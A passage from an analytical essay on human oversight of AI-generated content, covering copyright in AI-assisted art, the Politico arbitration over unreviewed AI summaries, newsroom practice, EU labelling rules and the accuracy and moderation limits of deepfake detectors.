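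Jason Allen is challenging that last point in a federal court in Colorado. He used the image generator Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won first place in the digital art competition at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. According to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*, he says he refined the image through more than 600 prompts and that the software was a tool like a camera. He relies on a nineteenth-century Supreme Court case that recognised copyright in a photograph.

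The comparison has some force, because a tourist who photographs a sunset with her phone usually owns the copyright, though she may have given the picture little thought, and Allen worked far harder. But the Office's test concerns control over what appears in the picture. The photographer in the old case chose the pose, costume and lighting himself, while Allen's 600 attempts could show either that he was steering the software closely or that he could not get it to do what he wanted. A court could help Allen by treating his selection among hundreds of images as creative, but that would also reward someone who generated 600 pictures at random and picked one.

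The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in January, asked the judge to rule against Allen without a trial. The case was still pending in July, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026).

Allen's application also shows how much copyright registration depends on applicants' honesty. He did not disclose that he had used AI. The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case* explains that the Office knew anyway because the prize had made the picture famous. Applicants are supposed to claim only their own contributions, but if a picture is obscure, an examiner may have no way to tell which parts those are.

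The publisher has only a modest financial incentive. Without copyright in its council reports, it could not use American copyright law to stop a rival from copying them, but a report on a council meeting has little value a week later. The rule matters much more to a film studio or a novelist, who may hope to sell the same work for decades.

### The Politico dispute

Journalists at Politico, an American political news company, had human oversight written into their first union contract in 2024. According to the NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the company had to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that would materially change people's duties or could lead to layoffs. Any AI used in newsgathering also had to meet Politico's ethical standards and include human oversight.

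The union objected to two products. Live Summaries covered the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate as they happened. Politico placed the summaries near the top of its home page without human editing and did not correct their factual errors. Capitol AI Report-Builder produced 500-word policy reports for paying subscribers. The reports carried headlines and cited journalists' articles, but no editor reviewed them, and some contained "glaring errors".

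In November 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract in both cases. He accepted that AI is faster, but found that AI as Politico had used it "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output", which he said were accuracy and reliability. After months of negotiation, Politico agreed to shut down Report-Builder and not to revive Live Summaries, according to NewsGuild's *VICTORY*.

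These details come from the union, which had an interest in stressing the errors. *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* (Ponsford, 2025) also attributes the findings to the union. Neither account gives an error rate or compares the summaries with what reporters write under the same pressure. The ruling is therefore good evidence that a contract can enforce oversight, but it shows little about how accurate the tools were.

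Unlike Article 50(4), the contract didn't let the company choose a label instead of a reviewer. It also applied to reports for individual subscribers, which might not count as "published" under the Commission's guidelines. But enforcement was slow. The union filed its grievances in August 2024, and the arbitrator ruled more than a year after the convention ended.

Politico gave up both tools without adding an editor to either. Waiting for an editor would have removed much of the live summaries' speed advantage, and the reports built on request would have required someone to be available for every subscriber. Once human review was compulsory, Politico may have had little reason to keep the tools, though the union's account does not include its reasons for giving them up.

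### Consent before production

When Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike in 2023, they bargained over their own involvement in media made with AI. Under the writers' agreement that year, AI could not count as a writer, studios could not force writers to use it, and studios had to tell writers if material they were given came from AI. Studios could still use AI to produce a draft, but they could not use that draft to reduce a writer's credit or pay.

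The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, obtained rules on "synthetic performers", computer-generated figures that look like real actors but are not recognisable as any particular one. A producer who wanted to use one in a human role had to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain. Producers generally needed a real actor's consent to make a digital replica of them. Both agreements were set to expire in 2026.

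These provisions dealt with whether a studio could use a machine at all and who was paid when it did. None required anyone to check the finished film. They let performers influence the plan while it could still change, but did little for viewers. An actor who consents to a replica and never sees the footage has made a real choice about her likeness, but she has no control over whether the scene is good or misleads anyone.

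### What happens in newsrooms

Davis and Attard did a two-phase study of how Australian newsrooms use generative AI. In the first phase, they found that newsrooms almost never used it to make material for publication. By the second, journalists were less worried and had found some low-risk uses, but they still rarely published AI-generated material. This was mainly because they were concerned about accuracy, readers' trust and journalism's role in public life, but a lack of resources also contributed.

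Australian journalists are unusually cautious about AI. In a 2025 survey that Davis and Attard cite, 63% had not used generative AI for work in the previous year, and 88% were concerned about its effect on the quality or integrity of journalism. In an international survey published the same year, 49% of journalists used AI every day. The comparison is only rough because the surveys had different questions and respondents.

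Many newsrooms distinguish between using AI to produce material for readers and using it internally, such as to transcribe interviews or summarise documents. This helps them decide where to concentrate review, but it can miss errors that enter early. Suppose a reporter asks AI to summarise a 400-page budget, and the summary leaves out a cut to school buses. She writes her article herself, and her editor checks every sentence in it against the summary. Both have followed the policy, but the article omits the cut, and they would have to check the budget itself to notice.

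Cizek and anlen (2025), in *We Must Protect Human Creativity from Being Flattened by AI*, worry that documentary makers will let AI fill gaps in memory or footage with "synthetic guesses" instead of grappling with what is missing. Their opinion column offers no cases, but it identifies a limit of reviewing finished work. An editor who watches a seamless sequence may never learn that there was a gap, so she can't ask whether the film-makers should have disclosed it.

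There is little evidence on what editors check when they approve AI-written copy. Davis and Attard report that newsroom editors scrutinize AI material before publication, but this describes policy rather than practice. Researchers could measure the practice by testing editors on articles with known errors, much as they have tested radiologists on mammograms.

### Does a human check reassure readers?

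Readers don't seem to find human oversight especially comforting. For its *Generative AI and News Report 2025*, the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism surveyed about 12,000 people in six countries, including Argentina, Japan and the United States. It asked how comfortable they were with news produced in different ways:

| How the news is produced | Share who are comfortable |
|---|---|
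| Entirely by AI | 12% |
| Mostly by AI, with some human oversight | 21% |
| Mostly by a human journalist, with some help from AI | 43% |
| Entirely by a human journalist | 62% |

In the survey, adding an overseer raises comfort by nine percentage points, and putting the journalist in charge raises it by another 22. People may have had good reason to doubt the overseer, since "some human oversight" could mean anything from a full fact-check to a glance. More people might have been comfortable if the question had described an editor who had verified every claim. The survey also asks people about news in general, and they may react differently to a useful article about their own street.

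Article 50(4) requires no label on an article that AI writes and an editor properly checks, so readers may not find out that they are reading a kind of article with which only about one in five are comfortable. The Commission would argue that the label exists to warn people about unreviewed text, and that a newspaper is responsible for everything it prints, whoever drafted it. That defence is reasonable if the aim is to prevent deception about facts, but less satisfactory for a reader who wants to know whether a person wrote the article.

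### Judgement or a signature?

The European labelling rule and American copyright law can give opposite answers about the same editor. Suppose the publisher takes editorial responsibility for an AI-written council report and also distributes it in the United States:

| What the editor did | Label needed in the EU? | Copyright in the US? |
|---|---|---|
| Approved it unread | Yes | No |
| Corrected the grammar | Yes | No, or next to none |
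| Checked every fact and found nothing to change | No | No |
| Rewrote half of it without checking the facts | Yes | Probably, in the passages she wrote |

The editor in the third row has used the most careful judgement, yet she owns nothing, and the article looks the same as if she had approved it unread. The editor in the last row has left plenty of evidence of her work, but that work doesn't include the checking that would protect a reader. A publisher could satisfy both laws by having one editor do both jobs, but paying for this would cancel much of the saving from automation.

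The copyright requirement is harder to satisfy with just a signature than the European labelling rule, because a court can compare the software's output with the final version. But it only comes up when someone tries to register the work or sues over it. Anyone can claim to have reviewed an article, and the European rule gives publishers a reason to claim this falsely if labels put readers off. Article 22 of the GDPR gives organisations a similar reason to add a token reviewer. The European Commission has at least defined review by what the reviewer does and explicitly excluded cursory approval.

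A regulator could test the claim without records of each review by comparing 100 unlabelled AI-written articles from the publisher's website with the council minutes. If 20 of them gave the wrong vote or the wrong sum of money, the publisher could not credibly say that an editor had checked the facts. Finding no errors would be much weaker evidence that she had, because the software might have been accurate on its own. To find out whether the editor catches mistakes, the publisher would have to plant errors in some of her drafts.

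## Can machines alone decide what is fake?

Large platforms receive far more videos than people could check, so they have good reason to let software look for fakes, and perhaps remove them too. Whether software could do this alone depends partly on how accurate it is, but also on how rare fakes are, what counts as fake, and whether the harm comes from the deception or from something else.

### A line between real and fake

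Jacobsen and Simpson (2023), in *The tensions of deepfakes*, argue that detection alone can't solve the problem. They borrow David Beer's idea that competing forces shape a technology, but only briefly mention his example of removing people versus keeping them. They focus more on the tension between what is new about deepfakes and what continues older conflicts, which they trace through pornography, politics and ideas of objectivity.

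Deepfakes first appeared in pornography, where people put women's faces on other women's bodies without their consent. The technique is new and needs only ordinary photographs of a face. But Jacobsen and Simpson also see it as a continuation of what the film theorist Laura Mulvey called the male gaze, the presentation of women in films as objects for men to look at.

Jacobsen and Simpson think people fear political deepfakes more than their use so far justifies. In March 2022, Meta and YouTube removed a deepfake of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, appearing to surrender to Russia. It was crude, with a head that looked too large and a voice that sounded too deep. Jacobsen and Simpson suspect that alarm about such videos is partly nostalgia for a time when everyone agreed on the facts, and they doubt that such a time existed. This part of their argument is now dated. Sam Gregory, who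 runs the human rights organisation WITNESS, had spent years asking people not to exaggerate the threat to elections. In an early 2024 interview with Carnegie Council, he said there was now real reason to worry, and mentioned faked audio in Bangladesh and Slovakia.

Jacobsen and Simpson describe automated detection as a new form of mechanical objectivity, because it rests on the hope that a machine can be impartial where people can't. They object that images have never been neutral records, since someone always chose the subject and the point of view. They also argue that building detectors gives companies like Meta and Google the power to decide what counts as real.

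The argument about power is stronger than the one about images. A photograph can be partial without being a deepfake, and whether Zelensky recorded that speech is a matter of fact. But a detector usually produces a probability that a post is fake, so someone at the company has to decide whether 60% or 99% is enough to remove it. Jacobsen and Simpson accept that "we have to detect deepfakes" and ask people to think critically about who defines them and how.

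### From a contest to real fakes

In 2019 Meta, then called Facebook, announced the Deepfake Detection Challenge with partners including Microsoft and several universities. *Countering Malicious DeepFakes* (2021), a survey of the field, reports that 2,114 teams took part. Their programs had to estimate the probability that each of 10,000 unfamiliar videos was fake. The organisers scored them by log loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes and is better when lower. A program that answered 50% for every video, without analysing any of them, would have scored about 0.69. According to *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020), 60% of submissions scored that or better, so about 40% did worse.

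Detectors have improved since then, but so have the fakes. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 88 websites, all of which people had come across in 2024 and suspected of being fake. The best commercial detectors correctly classified 78% of the videos, 82% of the images and 89% of the audio. Freely available detectors did much worse, often close to guessing, although they had been nearly perfect on the older collections their developers used.

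When the best image detector classified an image as fake, it was right 99% of the time, but it missed 29% of the fakes. If fakes were as common among a platform's uploads as they were in this collection, the platform could reasonably let such a tool remove images, but it would still need another way to find the fakes the tool missed.

People supplied the correct answers for this test. A team of seven searched for the original source of each item, read fact-checkers' reports and looked for signs such as lips out of step with the voice. They left out items they could not settle, so the scores don't cover the hardest cases. For some audio clips, they also required two commercial detectors to agree before labelling the clip fake, which probably inflates the audio scores. They also had to decide what "fake" meant. They labelled a video real if someone had dubbed a speech without altering the picture,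 but fake if AI had moved the speaker's lips to fit the new words. This supports Jacobsen and Simpson's point that people decide what counts as fake before any machine applies that definition.

Political deepfakes are harder still, at least in video. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested detection tools on 232 images and 173 videos from social media that outside fact-checkers or news organisations had verified as real or fake. The best commercial tool correctly classified 93.5% of the images, but the best of the three commercial tools tested on video was right only 77% of the time. Most of the videos were fake, so a program that always answered "fake" would have been right about 82% of the time. Some companies advertised accuracy above 98%, while four of the tools tested correctly classified fewer than 65% of the images.

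A single accuracy figure can easily mislead a buyer. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 detectors on 100 deliberately difficult images, 79 of them fake. A detector that always answered "fake" would score 79% on this set but be useless to a platform, because it would remove every genuine picture.

Detectors fail partly because their developers train them on old fakes. Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, describe a system whose developers keep retraining it on new ones. They tested it on video from generators that the oldest version had never seen. The oldest version gave a random fake a higher score than a random genuine item 86% of the time, and the newest did so 94% of the time. Miyachi and Uys work for the company that makes the system, so the result needs independent confirmation, but retraining plausibly helps.

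Ordinary sharing can also damage the evidence. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers compressed AI-generated crisis videos, shrank them, lowered the frame rate and added a fake news badge. One detector's score fell from 61.6% to 35.6%, although two others improved slightly. Detectors built on video-capable language models increasingly classified everything as real. The researchers made these videos for the test, but people routinely alter clips in similar ways when reposting them.

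### Can people tell?

People also do badly when they judge by eye. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, had 165 people sort real images from AI-generated ones, and they were right 54% of the time. Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 36 clips, half of them real, and they were right 60% of the time. They recognised 79% of the clips that AI made by animating a still image, but only 43% of those it made from a text description. They mistook 36% of the real clips for AI, which would be a serious problem if a platform let such viewers remove posts.

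People can be even worse at recognizing fake voices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which people mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker in 80% of cases.

People and machines seem to have different weaknesses. In *Is this real?*, people did no better than guessing on still pictures of faces, and software did far better. People beat the software on videos, perhaps because movement gave them more clues. In *Warning*, a 2023 experiment on faked speech, people misjudged a quarter of the clips. A detector trained on similar recordings separated real from fake perfectly, but detectors trained on other recordings did worse than guessing. When the researchers averaged many people's answers, the result was almost as accurate as the perfect detector.

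These experiments mostly measure what someone can notice in a few seconds. The people who labelled Deepfake-Eval-2024 instead looked for the original footage. When a second person rechecked a sample of their work, the two disagreed on fewer than one item in ten. Chandra and colleagues infer from this that a trained analyst would be right at least 90% of the time. That is a guess, since two analysts can agree and both be wrong, but searching for the source is clearly a better method than examining the picture alone. The housing caseworker has a similar advantage in being able to open the payslips.

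### People with a detector

People and detectors make different mistakes, so they might work well together. Matthew Groh and colleagues tested this in 2022 with videos from the Deepfake Detection Challenge. They found that crowds could become more accurate when they had a detector's estimate, according to *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum where members judge media together.

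Individuals benefit less from the detector's help. In Groh's experiment, people judged a video, saw the estimate of the detector that had won the challenge, and could then change their answer. The detector judged 78% of the 54 videos correctly. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), a later analysis of the experiment, suggests that simply showing people the detector's prediction may not change how they use the evidence in a video. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed the answers of 304 of the participants along with nine other datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer and fake hotel reviews.

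Across all ten datasets, people who were wrong switched to the AI's correct answer only 34% of the time, and they rejected its wrong answers 80% of the time. They evidently had trouble telling good advice from bad, but they mostly trusted the AI too little, which is the opposite of automation bias.

Berger and colleagues propose that a person and the AI each judge the item without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer. In all ten datasets in the reanalysis, this did better than giving people advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The researchers combined answers that people had already given, so nobody has yet shown that the method works as well in a moderation office. It also needs a second person for roughly a fifth to a half of the items.

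The method has a limit that matters for deepfakes. Suppose that each person is right with probability *p*, the detector is right with probability *m*, and their mistakes are unrelated. The final answer is right if the first person and the detector are both right, or if just one of them is and the second person sides with that one. The chance of a right answer is therefore *pm* + *p*²(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*mp*. With a detector that is right 78% of the time, the formula gives:

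| Accuracy of each person | Accuracy of the combination |
|---|---|
| 54% | 68% |
| 65% | 78% |
| 70% | 82% |
| 80% | 89% |

If people are right only 54% of the time, as they were with Pavão's images, adding them makes the detector's decisions worse. They need to be right about 65% of the time to help. A platform that wants people to improve on its detector therefore has to give them time and tools to investigate, or hire people who are good at the task.

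### One million uploads

A detector can be very accurate and still be wrong about most of the items it flags. Suppose a platform receives one million videos, 1% of them fake, and its detector correctly classifies 95% of the fake videos and 95% of the genuine ones. That accuracy is better than any result for video in Deepfake-Eval-2024.

| | Fake | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,500 | 49,500 | 59,000 |
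| Not flagged | 500 | 940,500 | 941,000 |

The detector finds nearly all the fakes, but only 16% of the videos it flags are fake. There are 99 genuine videos for every fake one, so wrongly flagging even 5% of the genuine ones produces far more false alarms than there are fakes. If the platform removed every flagged video, it would take down 49,500 genuine ones.

This is why human review returns. But the review helps only if it is good. Suppose the platform removes a flagged video only when a reviewer agrees that it is fake, and the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's:

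| What happens to flagged videos | Fakes removed | Genuine videos removed | Share of removals that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software removes them all | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| A reviewer glances and is right 60% of the time | 5,700 | 19,800 | 22% |
| A reviewer investigates and is right 95% of the time | 9,025 | 2,475 | 78% |

When people only glance at the videos, most removals are still mistakes, and the platform also puts back 3,800 fakes that the software had caught. Investigating each video works much better, but it takes almost 19,700 hours at 20 minutes a video, compared with about 490 hours for 30-second glances.

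The platform could also set the detector to flag fewer genuine videos. Miyachi and Uys report that when they allowed their system to flag only 1% of genuine videos, it caught 24% of the fakes in Deepfake-Eval-2024. Among the million uploads, that would mean flagging 2,400 fakes and 9,900 genuine videos. Four in five flags would still be false alarms, and 7,600 fakes would get through. Everyday uploads may be easier to classify than that collection, which people put together from videos they were unsure about, but reducing false alarms would still mean missing more fakes.

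The 1% is an assumption too. If half the videos were fake, 95% of the same detector's flags would be correct. Detectors are therefore more useful for a small set of videos that someone already has reason to doubt than for everything people upload. As AI-made videos become a larger share of uploads, a larger share of flags will be correct. Most AI-made videos may be harmless jokes or adverts, though, so the platform would still have to find the few that mislead or hurt someone.

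### Fewer moderators, and the appeals that remain

Some platforms are cutting the staff who would do this work. In August 2025, TikTok announced plans that put hundreds of British moderation jobs at risk, as it moved work to other European offices and outside firms and relied more on AI. It said automated systems already took down more than 85% of the posts it removed for breaking its rules. That figure doesn't measure how many of the removals were right, or how many bad posts the software missed.

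In January 2025, Meta said it would limit automated scanning to illegal and severe material, and wait for someone to report lesser violations before acting on them. It estimated that one or two in every ten of its recent removals might have been mistakes. These policies cover all kinds of posts, not just deepfakes. Meta's change still looks like a case of what Beer calls overstepping, though the shift in American politics that month gave the company another motive.

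Platforms also rely on appeals to correct the software's mistakes. The EU's Digital Services Act requires all but small platforms to let users complain about removals. Platforms must decide those complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely" by automated means. The word "solely" has the same weakness here as in Article 22 of the GDPR. Appeals may also correct few of the mistakes. If users appealed 5% of the 49,500 removals of genuine videos and every appeal succeeded, about 47,000 of those videos would stay down.

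In July 2024, the Oversight Board, a body Meta set up to review some appeals against its decisions, decided a case about an AI-generated nude image on Instagram that resembled an Indian public figure. A user had reported the image, but nobody reviewed the report within 48 hours, so Meta's system closed it automatically. The user appealed, which was the only other step Meta offered, and the system closed the appeal in the same way. No one at Meta had looked at the image, and the company removed it only after the Board took up the case.

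In June 2025 the Board ruled on a video that used a deepfake of the Brazilian footballer Ronaldo Nazário to promote an online game. It found that Meta left decisions about such scams to specialist teams and didn't allow its ordinary reviewers to enforce the rule against them, even when the signs were clear. The ordinary reviewers' oversight was therefore only nominal, although a person might have spotted this kind of fake.

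An earlier decision shows why detecting AI can be the wrong task. Someone had edited genuine footage of President Joe Biden with his adult granddaughter so that he seemed to touch her chest repeatedly. The edit didn't use AI, so even a perfect deepfake detector would not have flagged it. Meta's rule at the time covered only videos that AI had altered to make people appear to say things they hadn't said. This video met neither condition, and in February 2024 the Board agreed that it could stay up. But the Board called the rule "incoherent" and told Meta to focus on the harm a video could do instead of how it was made.

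### Recording where a picture came from

Another approach is to record a file's history from the start, so that nobody has to guess it later. *Regulating Reality* (Leibowicz, 2025) describes an early effort, led by Adobe, Microsoft, Twitter and *The New York Times* in 2020, that grew into C2PA, an open standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A camera or editing program that follows the standard attaches a signed record of how the file was made and changed. If anyone alters the record, the signature no longer matches.

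This method does not depend on spotting flaws in the picture, so it won't become less reliable as generators improve. But someone who wants to deceive can choose a generator that adds no record, or remove the record before posting. A missing record therefore proves little, since most genuine pictures don't have one either. Lin and colleagues warn that users who get used to labels on AI content may make the opposite mistake and assume that anything without a label is true. And as with a painting on a blockchain, a valid record doesn't show that the content is genuine, because a camera could sign a real photograph of a fake picture.

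Someone also has to decide which parts of the record viewers should see. In 2024 Meta began labelling posts "Made with AI", partly based on such records. Photographers complained that the label appeared on real photographs they had only retouched, and Meta changed it to "AI info". Gregory criticises proposed American laws for the same yes-or-no thinking, because a lot of ordinary content now includes a little AI. Leibowicz interviewed 23 people from technology companies, the media, civil society and government, and also found limits to how well AI labels help audiences. Provenance records give a reviewer better evidence than a detector's score, but the reviewer still has to interpret it.

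### When someone calls real footage fake

Genuine footage creates a different problem, because a politician caught on camera can claim that AI made the video. Researchers call the benefit he gets from public doubt the "liar's dividend". WITNESS runs a rapid response force for disputes like this, which passes contested material from journalists and others to experts in media forensics. In the Carnegie Council interview, Gregory said that perhaps most of the cases involved people using the fear of AI to dismiss real footage.

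A detector's score is of limited use in such a dispute. If a detector gives a protest video a 12% chance of being fake, the politician can cite the 12% as a reason to doubt it. An expert can look for other recordings of the protest, check the place and the weather, and explain her reasoning so that others can test it. She can also say that she doesn't know, an answer that an automatic removal system can't act on.

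Gregory doesn't expect detection to work at scale. He also opposes giving everyone the detection tools, because forgers could use them to refine their fakes until they pass. He would rather fund access and training for journalists, human rights workers and election officials, many of whom have neither. Whoever chooses those people will still have power over what the public believes, and Jacobsen and Simpson make a similar complaint about platforms. But several independent groups of experts could check one another's findings, while a platform's users can't inspect its detector.

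Expert review is slow and expensive, so it can handle only a small number of important cases. It would not help most of the 49,500 people whose videos the imaginary platform removed. The platform would probably help them more by not removing videos based on a detector's score alone.

### When everyone knows it is fake

Many sexual deepfakes deceive nobody. Jacobsen and Simpson argue that these videos are less about passing for real than about reinforcing men's control over images of women. After one British author they mention learned that someone had made such images of her, she felt exposed whenever she left the house and had panic attacks when she went running. Having a platform correctly label the images as AI would not have helped her. An early study they cite classed 96% of deepfakes as non-consensual pornography. The share may be lower now that so many people make AI images for other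 purposes, but the number of victims could still have grown.

A detector can estimate whether AI made an image, and a moderator can see that it is sexual, but neither can determine from the image whether the person in it agreed. An adult performer might license a digital copy of herself, and a stranger might use the same software to make an identical picture without asking her. Consent to a face-swapped video also involves at least two people, because the performer whose body appears in it may never have agreed to have her face replaced with another woman's.

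In its July 2024 decision, the Oversight Board asked Meta to change the wording of its rule from "derogatory" sexual images to "non-consensual" ones. It also recommended that Meta treat evidence of AI generation as a sign that consent is missing. Detection would then be useful, because a platform could remove the image first and let the person shown in it come forward if she had agreed. Some performers would temporarily lose legitimate posts, but that seems less harmful than leaving an abusive image up until its victim finds it.

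The EU is going further than labels by banning AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, according to the National Law Review. The law that postponed the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems added the bans. Whether an image of an adult is banned depends mainly on consent. Consent is no defence for images of children, though a reviewer may still have to judge whether the person shown is a child. The AI Act regulates the supply and use of AI systems, so the bans may prevent some images from being made, but platforms will still have to deal with those that people upload.

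The US Take It Down Act, signed in 2025, relies on the person shown in an intimate image, who knows whether she consented. She can ask a platform to remove the image, whether it is real or AI-generated, and the platform must do so within 48 hours of a valid request. She doesn't have to prove that the image is fake, and nobody has to guess what she agreed to. But she has to know that the image exists, and she may never find out if someone shares it in a private group.
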